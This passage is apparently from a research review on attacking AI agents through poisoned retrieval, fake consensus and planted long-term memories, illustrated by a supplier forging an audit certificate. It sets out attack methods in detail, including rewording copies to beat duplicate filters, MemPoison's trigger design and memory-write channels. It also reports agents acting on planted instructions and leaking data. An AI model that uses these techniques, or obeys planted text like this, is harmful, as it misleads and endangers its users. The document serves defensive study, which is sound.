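| Report cited the page (all runs) | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
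| Report named the invented product (all runs) | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report cited the page (runs where search returned it) | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Report named the product (runs where search returned it) | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the results table these figures are the share of reports that named the product in runs where the search had returned the edited page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named it. This overall rate is the share of runs that retrieved the page multiplied by the share of those runs in which the report named the product. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

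Much of the variation came from how each agent handles what it reads. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its notes, so it cited the edited page whenever the search returned it. OmniThink selects only the three chunks most similar to each section of its report, which excluded some of the planted passages. The topic also mattered. When the search returned the edited page, Co-STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of its reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 30%; STORM recommended the company in all of its reports, and the cryptocurrency appeared in none. For questions about weight-loss supplements, no agent received an edited page, because hardly any editable page recurred in the search results.

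Longer text was more effective, up to a point. In a test on one topic, cancelling an internet subscription, eight words got the invented service into 15–43% of the reports whose searches had returned the page. With about 21 words, the rate rose to 100% for Co-STORM and 89% for STORM, while OmniThink's rate showed no clear trend.

A short comment at the end of a long discussion can still influence an agent's report. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents full Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, on three pages per topic. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. When a search returned an edited page, 30–53% of reports named the product; across all runs, 18–31% did. The abstract describes this test as poisoning an entire subreddit, but the results are for three pages per topic. None of the agents filters text within a page, so they take in anything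 added to a thread along with the rest.

The last experiment was closer to a real danger. After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of medical supplement forums reported that people were already planting such recommendations there. The group adapted 460 questions from posts on such forums, mostly about compounds with little good evidence behind them, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. The search returned an edited page for 99 questions (21.5%), and the report named the fictitious compound for 46 (10%). That is well below the rates in the main test, mainly because the questions were more varied and led to the same page less often. When Co-STORM received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, almost as often as in the main test.

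### Blocking, screening and comparing

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from reading pages that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM again. The number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality score, which another language model assigned on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The drop in quality score is tiny, but they conclude that blocking protects the agent and makes its reports worse. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and hardly captures the loss of first-hand experience. That may be so, but it leaves their claim about quality largely unproven. The block also doesn't protect against smaller forums outside the list or compromised sites that aren't forums.

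Screening the incoming text worked badly. One common filter removes text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict, because some older attacks produced gibberish. The planted passages were more predictable than genuine forum comments, so this filter would tend to remove real users' comments and keep the attacker's text. Having a language model judge every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33–61%, or by 7–11% if it judged only pages from the eight platforms. The paper does not report how many planted passages the judge would catch.

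They also looked for signs of an attack in the finished reports. Attacked reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the cluster were to each other. This comparison is lenient, since two reports on the same question should be similar anyway. Still, the attack changes only a sentence or two, and someone checking a real report has no clean copy to compare it with.

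### Which kinds of source move a current model

ToxicRAG uses invented institutions, but the attack studies don't isolate how much the name attached to a claim matters when the claim stays the same. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this in October 2026 on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They varied only the stated source, which was the user, an unnamed acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called itself.

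Claims from every kind of source changed some answers. The acquaintance had less influence than the user, and the credible outside sources had far more. Output from the lookup tool was particularly influential. Most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user reported that a tool had returned the answer, so the effect seems to come mainly from the apparent evidence of a lookup result and only partly from its arrival as tool output. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

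This is sensible behaviour if the labels are true. But an attacker can write the label as well as the claim, and the models in this test could not check whether any textbook or expert had said what the prompt attributed to them. The supplier's PDF could report a pass and falsely attribute it to an accredited inspector. A false entry in a database that the assistant queries through a tool might be even more dangerous.

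The experiment is simpler than a real attack because the models were given a bare sentence and no competing documents. It also used questions the models could already answer. No model has learned from its training whether this supplier passed last year's audit, so the purchasing assistant has less information to contradict a false claim than these models had.

### Objections

The most obvious weakness of the attacks on closed corpora is that the attacker needs access. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, run a hostile website or have an insider add the text, and they cite an estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But none of the RAG experiments above tested whether anyone could get a text into a guarded collection. For a company, that depends on who can add files, and the purchasing team lets its suppliers add them.

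WARP needs no privileged access, but its simulation adds the planted words directly to the search snippet. A real search engine selects which words of a page to display and may never show the attacker's comment. The tests with full threads avoid this problem. Both versions depend on the comment surviving moderation long enough to be indexed, which the Cornell Tech group did not test. The group also chose the target pages from records of the agents' own searches. An attacker could obtain such records by running the same open-source agent, but would have to guess which pages a commercial agent retrieves.

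Many of the other tests largely assume that the planted text will be retrieved. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG copy the target question into the planted text, and CorruptRAG's text reached the top five for 98–100% of questions on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Real users word their questions in their own way, and real corpora contain many more competing documents than the small indexes in *ToxicRAG*. In WARP's supplement test, only 21.5% of questions led to an edited page, which shows that retrieval can't be assumed. This matters less for an attacker who, like the supplier, can predict the question.

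It is harder to judge how much the age of the tested models matters. No attack described here has a published result on a leading model of 2026. PoisonedRAG's models date from around 2023, and WARP relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Stronger models may resist slightly better, since both versions of CorruptRAG succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini in all three collections, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Commercial agents may also choose their sources differently. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to editable platforms, compared with only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's. The Cornell Tech group could not see which pages those two agents had read without citing them, and did not attack either one.

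The October 2026 results suggest that newer models are not necessarily resistant. In a further test, Shapira and colleagues made half of the suggestions correct, using questions that the model had first got wrong for that half. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer and generation, adopted 78% and 98%. These percentages include both errors adopted and corrections accepted, so a lower figure is not necessarily better. Opus 5 was also far less likely to change its answer when the source was right.

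Attempts to make models more resistant had the same problem. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to the user also made them less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. The more a frontier model's deference to the user fell, the more its acceptance of reliable sources tended to fall (a correlation of 0.87). A purchasing assistant made resistant enough to ignore the forged certificate might also ignore the auditor's next genuine report.

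## How can one source be made to look like many?

To back up its forged certificate, the supplier can create a fake consensus by having one person write six web pages that each report a pass. An assistant that finds these pages may tell the buyer that six sources confirm the result.

An evidence root is the original observation or document from which one or more reports derive. If six inspectors had each visited the factory and reported what they saw, their reports would have six roots, but the supplier's six pages share one. In a fake consensus, the reader mistakes the number of reports for the number of roots.

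### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two sources supports a claim because, if the claim were false, both would have to be wrong in the same way. That is unlikely if the sources are independent, but if one copied the other, a single mistake explains both reports.

Suppose the buyer starts with even odds that the supplier passed, and that each report is right 70% of the time. A report of a pass is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely if the supplier passed as if it failed. Each independent report multiplies the odds by that amount, so after n independent reports of a pass, each right with probability p:

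odds(pass : fail) = (p / (1 − p))ⁿ

| What the buyer has read | Odds of a pass | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 2.33 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Two independent reports | 5.44 to 1 | 0.845 |
| Six independent reports | 161 to 1 | 0.994 |
| Six copies of one report | 2.33 to 1 | 0.70 |

The copies add no evidence because they would repeat the original's "passed" whether or not the supplier had passed. An assistant that took them for independent reports would put the chance of error at 0.6% rather than 30%. Even 30% is too low, because the supplier would have claimed a pass either way. If the buyer knew who wrote the six pages, they would not change the odds that the supplier had passed.

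Many real cases fall between these extremes. Two journalists who read the same audit report may each notice something the other missed, so the second article adds some evidence, though less than a second audit would. (Calculating how much less is a matter for provenance methods.)

### What the reports alone cannot reveal

The arithmetic is easy for a reader who knows which reports are copies. In August 2026, Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that a reader who sees only the reports can't always get it right. The title refers to the Sybil attack in computer security, where one participant poses as many. Bara applies the idea to evidence. Let Θ be the unknown truth, R the reports already received and Z a new report. Z is an "epistemic Sybil extension" if

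I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the information that Z adds about Θ for someone who already has R. The definition doesn't include wording or authorship, so a new article by a different author in different words can add nothing, while a second inspector's report adds evidence even if it matches the first word for word.

The proof needs only two reports, both of which say that the supplier passed. If one is a copy, the right probability is 0.70, and if they are independent, it is 0.845. A rule that sees only the reports receives the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, q. Whatever q is, its error in one case or the other is at least half the gap:

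largest error ≥ ½ · [p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) − p]

For p = 0.7 the minimum is about 0.072, which the rule reaches by answering 0.772 and being off by that amount in both cases. Choosing q at random doesn't lower this bound on the average error. With six reports the minimum rises to 0.147, because the gap between 0.70 and 0.994 is wider. The proof also assumes the rule is given the reliability of each report, which a real assistant seldom has.

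If half of all second reports were copies, a system that knew this could answer 0.75 and be well calibrated over many questions. That policy is reasonable for ordinary news, but it fails against the supplier, who produces only copies and chooses which questions to produce them for.

Bara accepts that similar wording is often a clue to a shared origin. The proof rules out only a method that works in every case from the text alone. To do better, a system needs information from outside the reports, such as who wrote each one and what they had read, though such records also have limits.

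### Confidence that grows with the number of copies

Bara also measured how much harm miscounting does, using more than 20,000 calls to a small language model described only as "Haiku-class". The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to calculate the total. The memo's total differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount, so every report based on that memo inherited the same error.

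A statistical formula then combined the model's reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The naive version of the formula treated all reports as independent. Across 300 companies, its coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true revenue, fell from 94.0% with one report to 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo.

The interval narrowed as if each report had brought new data, but the average of the reports hardly became more accurate. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the variance of the error by about 18%, whereas independent reports would have divided it by 32. Part of the reason is that rereading the memo cannot remove the memo's own error. The model also tended to repeat its mistakes across readings, with an estimated correlation of 0.72 between the errors.

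A second test held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, the naive formula's coverage was 0.400. With 16 memos about the same company, each with its own error, coverage was 0.927, and a formula that accounted for which reports shared a memo did no better. The overconfidence therefore came from the reports' shared origin rather than their number.

The work is a single-author preprint that used one small model and one type of synthetic document. It also combined the reports with a formula, so the figures don't show how confident a language model would become after reading 32 reports.

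### Similar wording and shared origin

A system without records of origin might try to count sources by grouping similar texts. Bara tested a filter that turned each report's explanation into an embedding and treated close neighbours as one source. For each of 200 companies, the filter processed four reports, drawn either from one memo or from four. Before filtering, a program replaced the explanations with template text that was either similar or dissimilar across the four reports, so that wording and origin could be varied separately. It left the revenue estimates unchanged.

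A good filter would have counted one source when there was one memo and four when there were four. Changing the wording moved this filter's average count by 1.43, while going from one memo to four moved it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. At every setting, the filter made the wrong decision on about 85% or more of the pairs in one of the two hard cases, which were separate memos described alike and a single memo described in different ways.

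This was a very hard test, because the templates contained no details from any particular report. Real articles include names, quotations and figures that can reveal a copy. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used real news to test a detector that compares overlapping five-word sequences. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. When they asked three language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to reword the same 200 articles while keeping every fact and name, the detector linked none of the reworded versions to their originals. An attacker can therefore defeat this kind of detector with one ordinary request to a small model.

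Copying alone is not evidence of bad intent. In a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, the detector matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Metales and colleagues examined 150 of the matched pairs and found mostly news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, and licensed content. Another 27 pairs were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices. A purchasing assistant that searches the web will regularly find legitimate articles that look like several sources but come from one.

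### How models respond to copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models had no prior knowledge to draw on, and without any report they accepted almost none of the claims. These are the shares they accepted with reports from invented news outlets:

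| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

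The two small models treated copies from three outlets as strong confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most discerning, and its rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But it accepted every lie that arrived in three different wordings, so the precaution that protected it from crude copying did not work against rewording.

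The model's response to the note also doesn't show that it was counting sources. Three copies of one story provide no more evidence than one report, so a model that counted sources should have accepted about 64% of the claims. It accepted none, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people. Metales and colleagues conclude that it took the note as a warning. If so, someone could suppress a true report by labelling it a reprint.

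More copies didn't always work better. Both small models accepted fewer lies with ten identical reports than with three (44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4). All four models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

### Repetition against a more credible source

Nothing in that experiment contradicted the false claims, whereas the supplier's pages have to compete with the auditor's report. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) is closer to the supplier's case. It tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables that gave different values for one detail of an invented person, place or product, and had to choose between them. The tables carried the names of invented sources.

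With one table on each side, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side an advantage in three different ways and measured how far the models' preference moved:

| Evidence against one government table | Average shift in preference | Which side the models favoured |
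|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two social media users | 34 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from one social media user | 30 points | Social media |
| One table, credited to two social media users | 6 points | Government |

A user who repeats a claim adds no evidence, but a second user might have checked it separately. Yet showing the models the text twice reversed their preference even when both copies had the same author, while naming two authors above one copy changed little. All 13 models favoured the repeated table over the government's table.

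Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition affect their choice. This moved preferences back towards the government table, but usually not far enough to restore the original ranking. The instructions helped less when two different users had posted the competing table. It was more effective to combine a prompt about credibility with further training, in which Gemma 3 4B learned to answer the same way with and without repetition. When a government source competed with social media, this combination reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7.

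The models had to pick one of two values without reasoning step by step, and Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have solved this artificial version of the problem. The results also don't fully agree with those of Metales and colleagues. Llama 3.2 3B, which was tested in both studies, favoured a table that one social media user had posted twice but accepted none of the lies that one news outlet had printed three times. Repetition may be enough to influence a choice between two answers without making a claim acceptable on its own, but neither study tested this.

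### Six copies or six versions

An attacker who expects a filter for duplicates can vary the wording of the planted passages. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, July 2026) tests this tactic with "polymorphic" passages, which take different forms but support the same false answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote six passages of about 100 words for each question, and Qwen2.5 72B rejected groups in which too many supported the correct answer.

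To compare varied passages with near-identical ones, Lee and Kim bypassed the retriever. For each of 500 questions they gave Qwen2.5 72B a fixed set of ten passages, consisting of six false ones, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers. They sorted the model's answers into four groups:

| Outcome | Six near-identical passages | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
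| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Refusal to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Varied wording made the attacker's answer almost six times as common, though the reason is less clear. The model may give less weight to obvious duplicates. Six copies also share any weakness in the original passage, whereas at least one of six differently worded versions is likely to state the false answer clearly. When Lee and Kim checked 100 of the varied groups by hand, only 76 met their strict standard for supporting the attacker's answer, so weak passages were not rare.

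Varied passages are also harder to detect. A filter based on shared words detected every group of copies but no group of varied passages. A filter based on embeddings did better than Bara's test would suggest. At one setting, it detected 86% of the varied groups while wrongly flagging 1.8% of genuine passage pairs on the same topic. To detect almost all of the varied groups, it had to flag 12.1% of the genuine pairs.

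### Why attack success rate alone misleads

The attack success rate counts only the second row of that table. By this measure, the six copies almost always failed, with a success rate of 4.0%. Yet the model gave the correct answer slightly less often with the copies than with the varied passages. Suppressing the correct answer would still help a supplier whose customers renew by default.

Models that give the attacker's answer equally often can also differ in how often they refuse or give another wrong answer. On the larger set of 2,982 questions, again with the fixed mix of ten passages, Qwen2.5 72B gave the attacker's answer 21.2% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 21.0%. But Qwen refused 36.0% of the questions and gave another wrong answer to 23.8%, while GPT-OSS refused 19.5% and gave another wrong answer to 41.0%. After a refusal, the buyer at least knows to look elsewhere. Some of this difference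 between the models is an artefact, because 14–23% of GPT-OSS's responses ran past a length limit and the scoring counted them as wrong answers.

Counting all four outcomes risks blaming the attack for failures that would have happened anyway. Without any planted text, Qwen2.5 72B answered only 46.7% of these questions correctly under a scoring rule that required an exact match. Lee and Kim emphasise that refusals and other wrong answers made up 47–66% of all output when the planted passages went through the normal retriever. But for Qwen with one of the two retrievers, that share was 52% before the attack and 47% during it. The attack mostly turned correct answers and refusals into the attacker's answer.

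Following the same questions before and after the attack avoids this problem. Of the questions Qwen had answered correctly with clean documents, it still answered 30% correctly with the fixed mix. It gave the attacker's answer to 26%, refused 31% and gave some other wrong answer to 12%. The attack success rate would count only the 26%, which is little more than a third of the correct answers lost.

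Lee and Kim tested only one ratio, six false passages to two correct ones, which favours the attacker. They also compared copied passages with varied ones on only one model, from 2024.

### When the model knows where reports come from

The strongest models of late 2026 can weigh dependent reports correctly when told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models 2,976 small puzzles. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each gave three reports on it. A single report was right 65% of the time, and the dependence between reports from one source ranged from none to complete. The prompt stated the accuracy and the dependence, so every puzzle had an exact correct probability.

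Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct values at every level of dependence, but the smaller models did not. When the three reports from a source were pure copies and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight in most cases, so its estimates stayed too close to the starting probability.

The best models, then, can do the arithmetic. But a model reading the supplier's six pages isn't told that one person wrote them all, and it can't weight them correctly without knowing that. Shao and colleagues gave their models this kind of information, which Bara's proof shows is missing from the reports. Their puzzles were also far tidier than web pages, where even an honest account of who copied whom would be incomplete.

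### Isn't it sensible to trust a majority?

Most agreement people come across is not staged, and ignoring it leaves them less confident than they should be. If six inspectors really had visited the factory, a buyer who counted them as one would assign a probability of 0.70 when the evidence justified 0.994.

Agreement between language models can be good evidence too. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined academic references that several models produced for the same prompts. Only 16.5% of the references matched a real record, but 87.4% of those given by at least two models did, as did 97% of those given by five or more. Models seldom invent the same reference, so one that more than one model gives is usually real.

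Shao and colleagues measured how excessive suspicion worsens models' answers by telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and gave worse answers because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent reports, but it improved when the reports were copies. A blanket rule against counting repeated reports can therefore hurt models that already weigh them properly.

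These results support trusting a majority whose members can err independently, but an attacker removes that condition. In an experiment in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from three vendors read the same thoroughly poisoned documents. They agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. The models had been built separately, but everything they read came from the attacker. Invented references rarely match because nobody coordinates them, whereas the supplier's six pages were designed to agree.

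How far to trust a majority should therefore depend on whether anyone gains by faking it. Counting sources is a fairly safe way to settle the height of a mountain, but not the result of a supplier's audit, because the supplier has a motive to fake agreement and the means to publish it.

Metales and colleagues tested simple counting in a simulated stream of news where each true claim came from one to three independent sources and each lie came from one source plus ten copies. A rule that believed any claim with three reports accepted every lie and only a quarter of the true claims. A second rule required two separate sources and used a near-copy detector to group reports that should count as one source. It still accepted 57% of the lies and rejected half of the true claims. The detector recognised 92% of copies, but with ten copies per lie it was likely to miss at least one, which then counted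 as a second source. An attacker can therefore improve a lie's chances under this rule by sending more copies.

Removing the detected copies and letting a language model judge the remaining reports worked better. When four models saw only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies they accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The method did nothing against reworded copies, which the detector couldn't link. It also didn't help when two sources agreed on a lie and each wrote their own account, because neither text was a copy of the other. The rule requiring two separate sources accepted all of those lies.

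## How does a false memory get stored and used later?

To influence answers about the audit, a forged certificate in the purchasing team's files has to rank among the top passages every time someone asks. But if the agent reads it once and saves a note that the supplier passed, the agent can use that note to answer later questions even after someone deletes the certificate. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an attack on a system without memory affects only a single request, whereas a false statement that enters memory once can come back in every later session that matches it.

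The supplier only has to send a PDF that leads the agent to store the claim. It doesn't need to access the agent's memory or take part in the later conversation.

### Three steps and their product

The attack succeeds only if the agent writes the false entry, a later query retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The chance of success is the product of three rates, each conditional on the step before:

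Pr(success) = Pr(write) × Pr(retrieve | write) × Pr(act | retrieve)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured all three rates for what they call sleeper memory poisoning. In this attack, a document leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which has no effect until a related conversation. They used 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs the goal was to change what the assistant says, for example by favouring a brand, and in 200 it was to change what an agent does with its tools. These are the rates when the later query was related to the false memory:

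| Model | Statements: written × retrieved × acted on | Product | Agent actions: written × retrieved × acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% × 94% × 42% | 39% | 97.0% × 98% × 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% × 92% × 54% | 50% | 91.5% × 96% × 79% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% × 91% × 69% | 40% | 6.5% × 94% × 60% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% × 90% × 83% | 66% | 67.0% × 95% × 89% | 57% |
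| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% × 91% × 78% | 67% | 81.0% × 95% × 82% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% × 95% × 85% | 78% | 88.5% × 95% × 80% | 67% |

For GPT-5.5 and statements, the calculation is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50. The model stored almost every false memory, but the attack changed its later answers only about half the time.

The products are estimates because Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later steps separately from the writing step, which let them test models that rarely store false entries. When they linked the three steps, the attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of cases for statements and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions. The highest product for actions was 79%, well above the 66.0% maximum in the linked test. This may be because the goals a model readily stores aren't the ones it most readily acts on.

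Agents that retrieved a false memory relevant to their task took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations. *Hidden in Memory* describes these figures as retrieval rates in its introduction, but its results table shows that they measure action after retrieval. When the query was unrelated, the system retrieved the false memory only 3–18% of the time, and models acted on it in at most 17% of cases. These low rates offer little protection against the supplier, since someone will eventually ask about the audit.

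Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks by hand on the public web version of each of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi stored it in 22. These results show that the method also works on real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

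### Facts, preferences and instructions

The supplier could try to plant any of these in the agent's memory:

- a false fact, such as "the supplier passed its last audit"
- a false preference attributed to the user, such as "the buyer accepts suppliers' own certificates"
- an instruction, such as "renew this supplier without opening the audit file"

The buyer can check a false fact against the auditor's report. A false preference is harder to catch because no document contradicts it and only the buyer knows it is wrong. It also carries the buyer's authority, since a personal assistant is supposed to follow its user's preferences. A stored instruction tells the agent what to do without making a claim about the audit.

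Sleeper memory poisoning starts as a prompt injection and often leaves a false claim about the user in the assistant's memory. Microsoft found web buttons that similarly use prompt injection to try to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source.

A false statement stored in memory can be enough to redirect an agent's actions. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email giving a false new address for a colleague. The agent stores the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Their attack, GhostWriter, covers 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation. Each has a directive version, which contains orders, and a descriptive version, which contains false claims or polite requests. Descriptive messages could often corrupt the agent's work or make it leak information,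 but were much less effective at making it break limits the user had set, such as a ban on sending email without review.

A true instruction can also become false when an agent saves it. In an example from *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent reads a temporary instruction in a document for registering a new vendor and saves it as a lasting supplier preference, without the time limit. Unless the user has the rule removed, the agent makes an error weeks later. Every combination of agent software and model in the benchmark was vulnerable to memory attacks.

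### How an agent comes to write the entry

In June 2026, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identified four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction:** Text tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as told.
- **Standing policy:** The developer has told the agent to save relevant or important information, and the agent decides that a passage qualifies.
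- **Compaction:** When the context fills up or a session ends, the agent summarises what has happened and stores the summary.
- **Experience:** After finishing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

Only the first channel needs a command in the attacker's text. In the others, the model decides for itself what is worth keeping, so a forged certificate can enter memory because it looks relevant to the purchasing team's work. Dash and colleagues trace the risk to nine weaknesses:

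| Where it lies | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It has no firm boundary between instructions and data | Instruction |
| Model | It can't reliably tell which source a claim came from | Policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to save is vague | Policy |
| Prompt | The compaction prompt treats trusted and untrusted text alike | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks an entry before it reaches the store | Instruction, policy, compaction |
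| System | Text from all sources shares one context | Instruction, policy, compaction |
| System | An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying long text | Compaction |
| System | Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it | Experience |
| System | The agent refines a poisoned skill each time it runs without an error | Experience |

Early research largely ignored how false memories get stored. AgentPoison (2024), the starting point for much of this work, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's database. It tuned a short trigger phrase that makes the retriever select the poisoned record whenever a query contains the phrase. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested AgentPoison with an attacker who could only talk to the agent. The attack succeeded in 43–72% of trials when the memory kept every message word for word, and in 0–31% with three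 systems that select and rewrite what they store (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0). These systems often discarded the trigger as noise, reworded it, or stored it separately from the false claim.

Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, also called MemPoison, to survive this process. It joins the trigger and the false claim in a sentence that needs both to make sense, and makes the trigger look like a name, because models usually keep names when they rewrite text. It also tunes the trigger so that texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary entries. With one poisoned entry among 2,000 genuine ones, the attack succeeded in 77–95% of trials on the same three systems. In a test on Mem0 without the joining sentence, the attack never succeeded.

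The later query has to contain the trigger phrase, so the attacker must also get that phrase into something the user asks or has the agent read. This suits an attacker who wants the false memory to stay hidden from everyone else, but the supplier would rather have its claim come up whenever anyone asks about the audit.

The model that decides what to store can matter more than the one that answers. When a separate memory system wrote the entries, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the poisoned entry in 88% of trials. In Hermes Agent, an open-source agent where the model also chooses what to save, Claude stored only 20% of the entries and the attack succeeded in 12% of trials. In the same agent, the attack succeeded in 71% of trials with GPT-5.4 and 96–100% with four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. It rarely stored false entries about agent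 actions but acted on 60% of the relevant ones it retrieved.

Some products use a cheaper background model to write memories from the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five such models, and the share of false memories stored ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The background model received only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be stored.

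### Agents that write and recall readily

Dash and colleagues group attacks into six classes and test them with a benchmark called MPBench, which has 3,240 attack cases. Each case checks whether the false entry reached memory and then, in a new session, whether the agent's response to a related request reflected it. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "followed" is the share of stored entries that changed the later response, so it combines retrieval and action:

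| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw: written / followed | Hermes Agent: written / followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An order to save something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command insertion | An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | A claim repeated so often that the summary keeps it | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
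| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false fact that looks worth saving | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task that leads the agent to save a harmful step in a skill | not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent saves information more freely and compacts its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters. It also places its stored memory in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves stored memory only when it calls a search tool. The memory features that help an agent on long tasks therefore also seem to make it easier to poison.

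The ratio between the two agents' rates is largest for false facts, the class closest to the forged certificate. These attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes Agent. However, comparing two agents can't show how much each design choice contributed, and either agent might behave differently with another model. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the agent received the attacker's text in a labelled block, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool.

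### Whether the entry comes back

An entry may sit in memory without ever affecting an answer. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool result through long sequences of ordinary tasks, such as managing email or bank payments. It compared five memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora), mainly with GPT-5.6 Luna. The planted text was an instruction, such as to forward invoices, so the results are weaker evidence about false facts.

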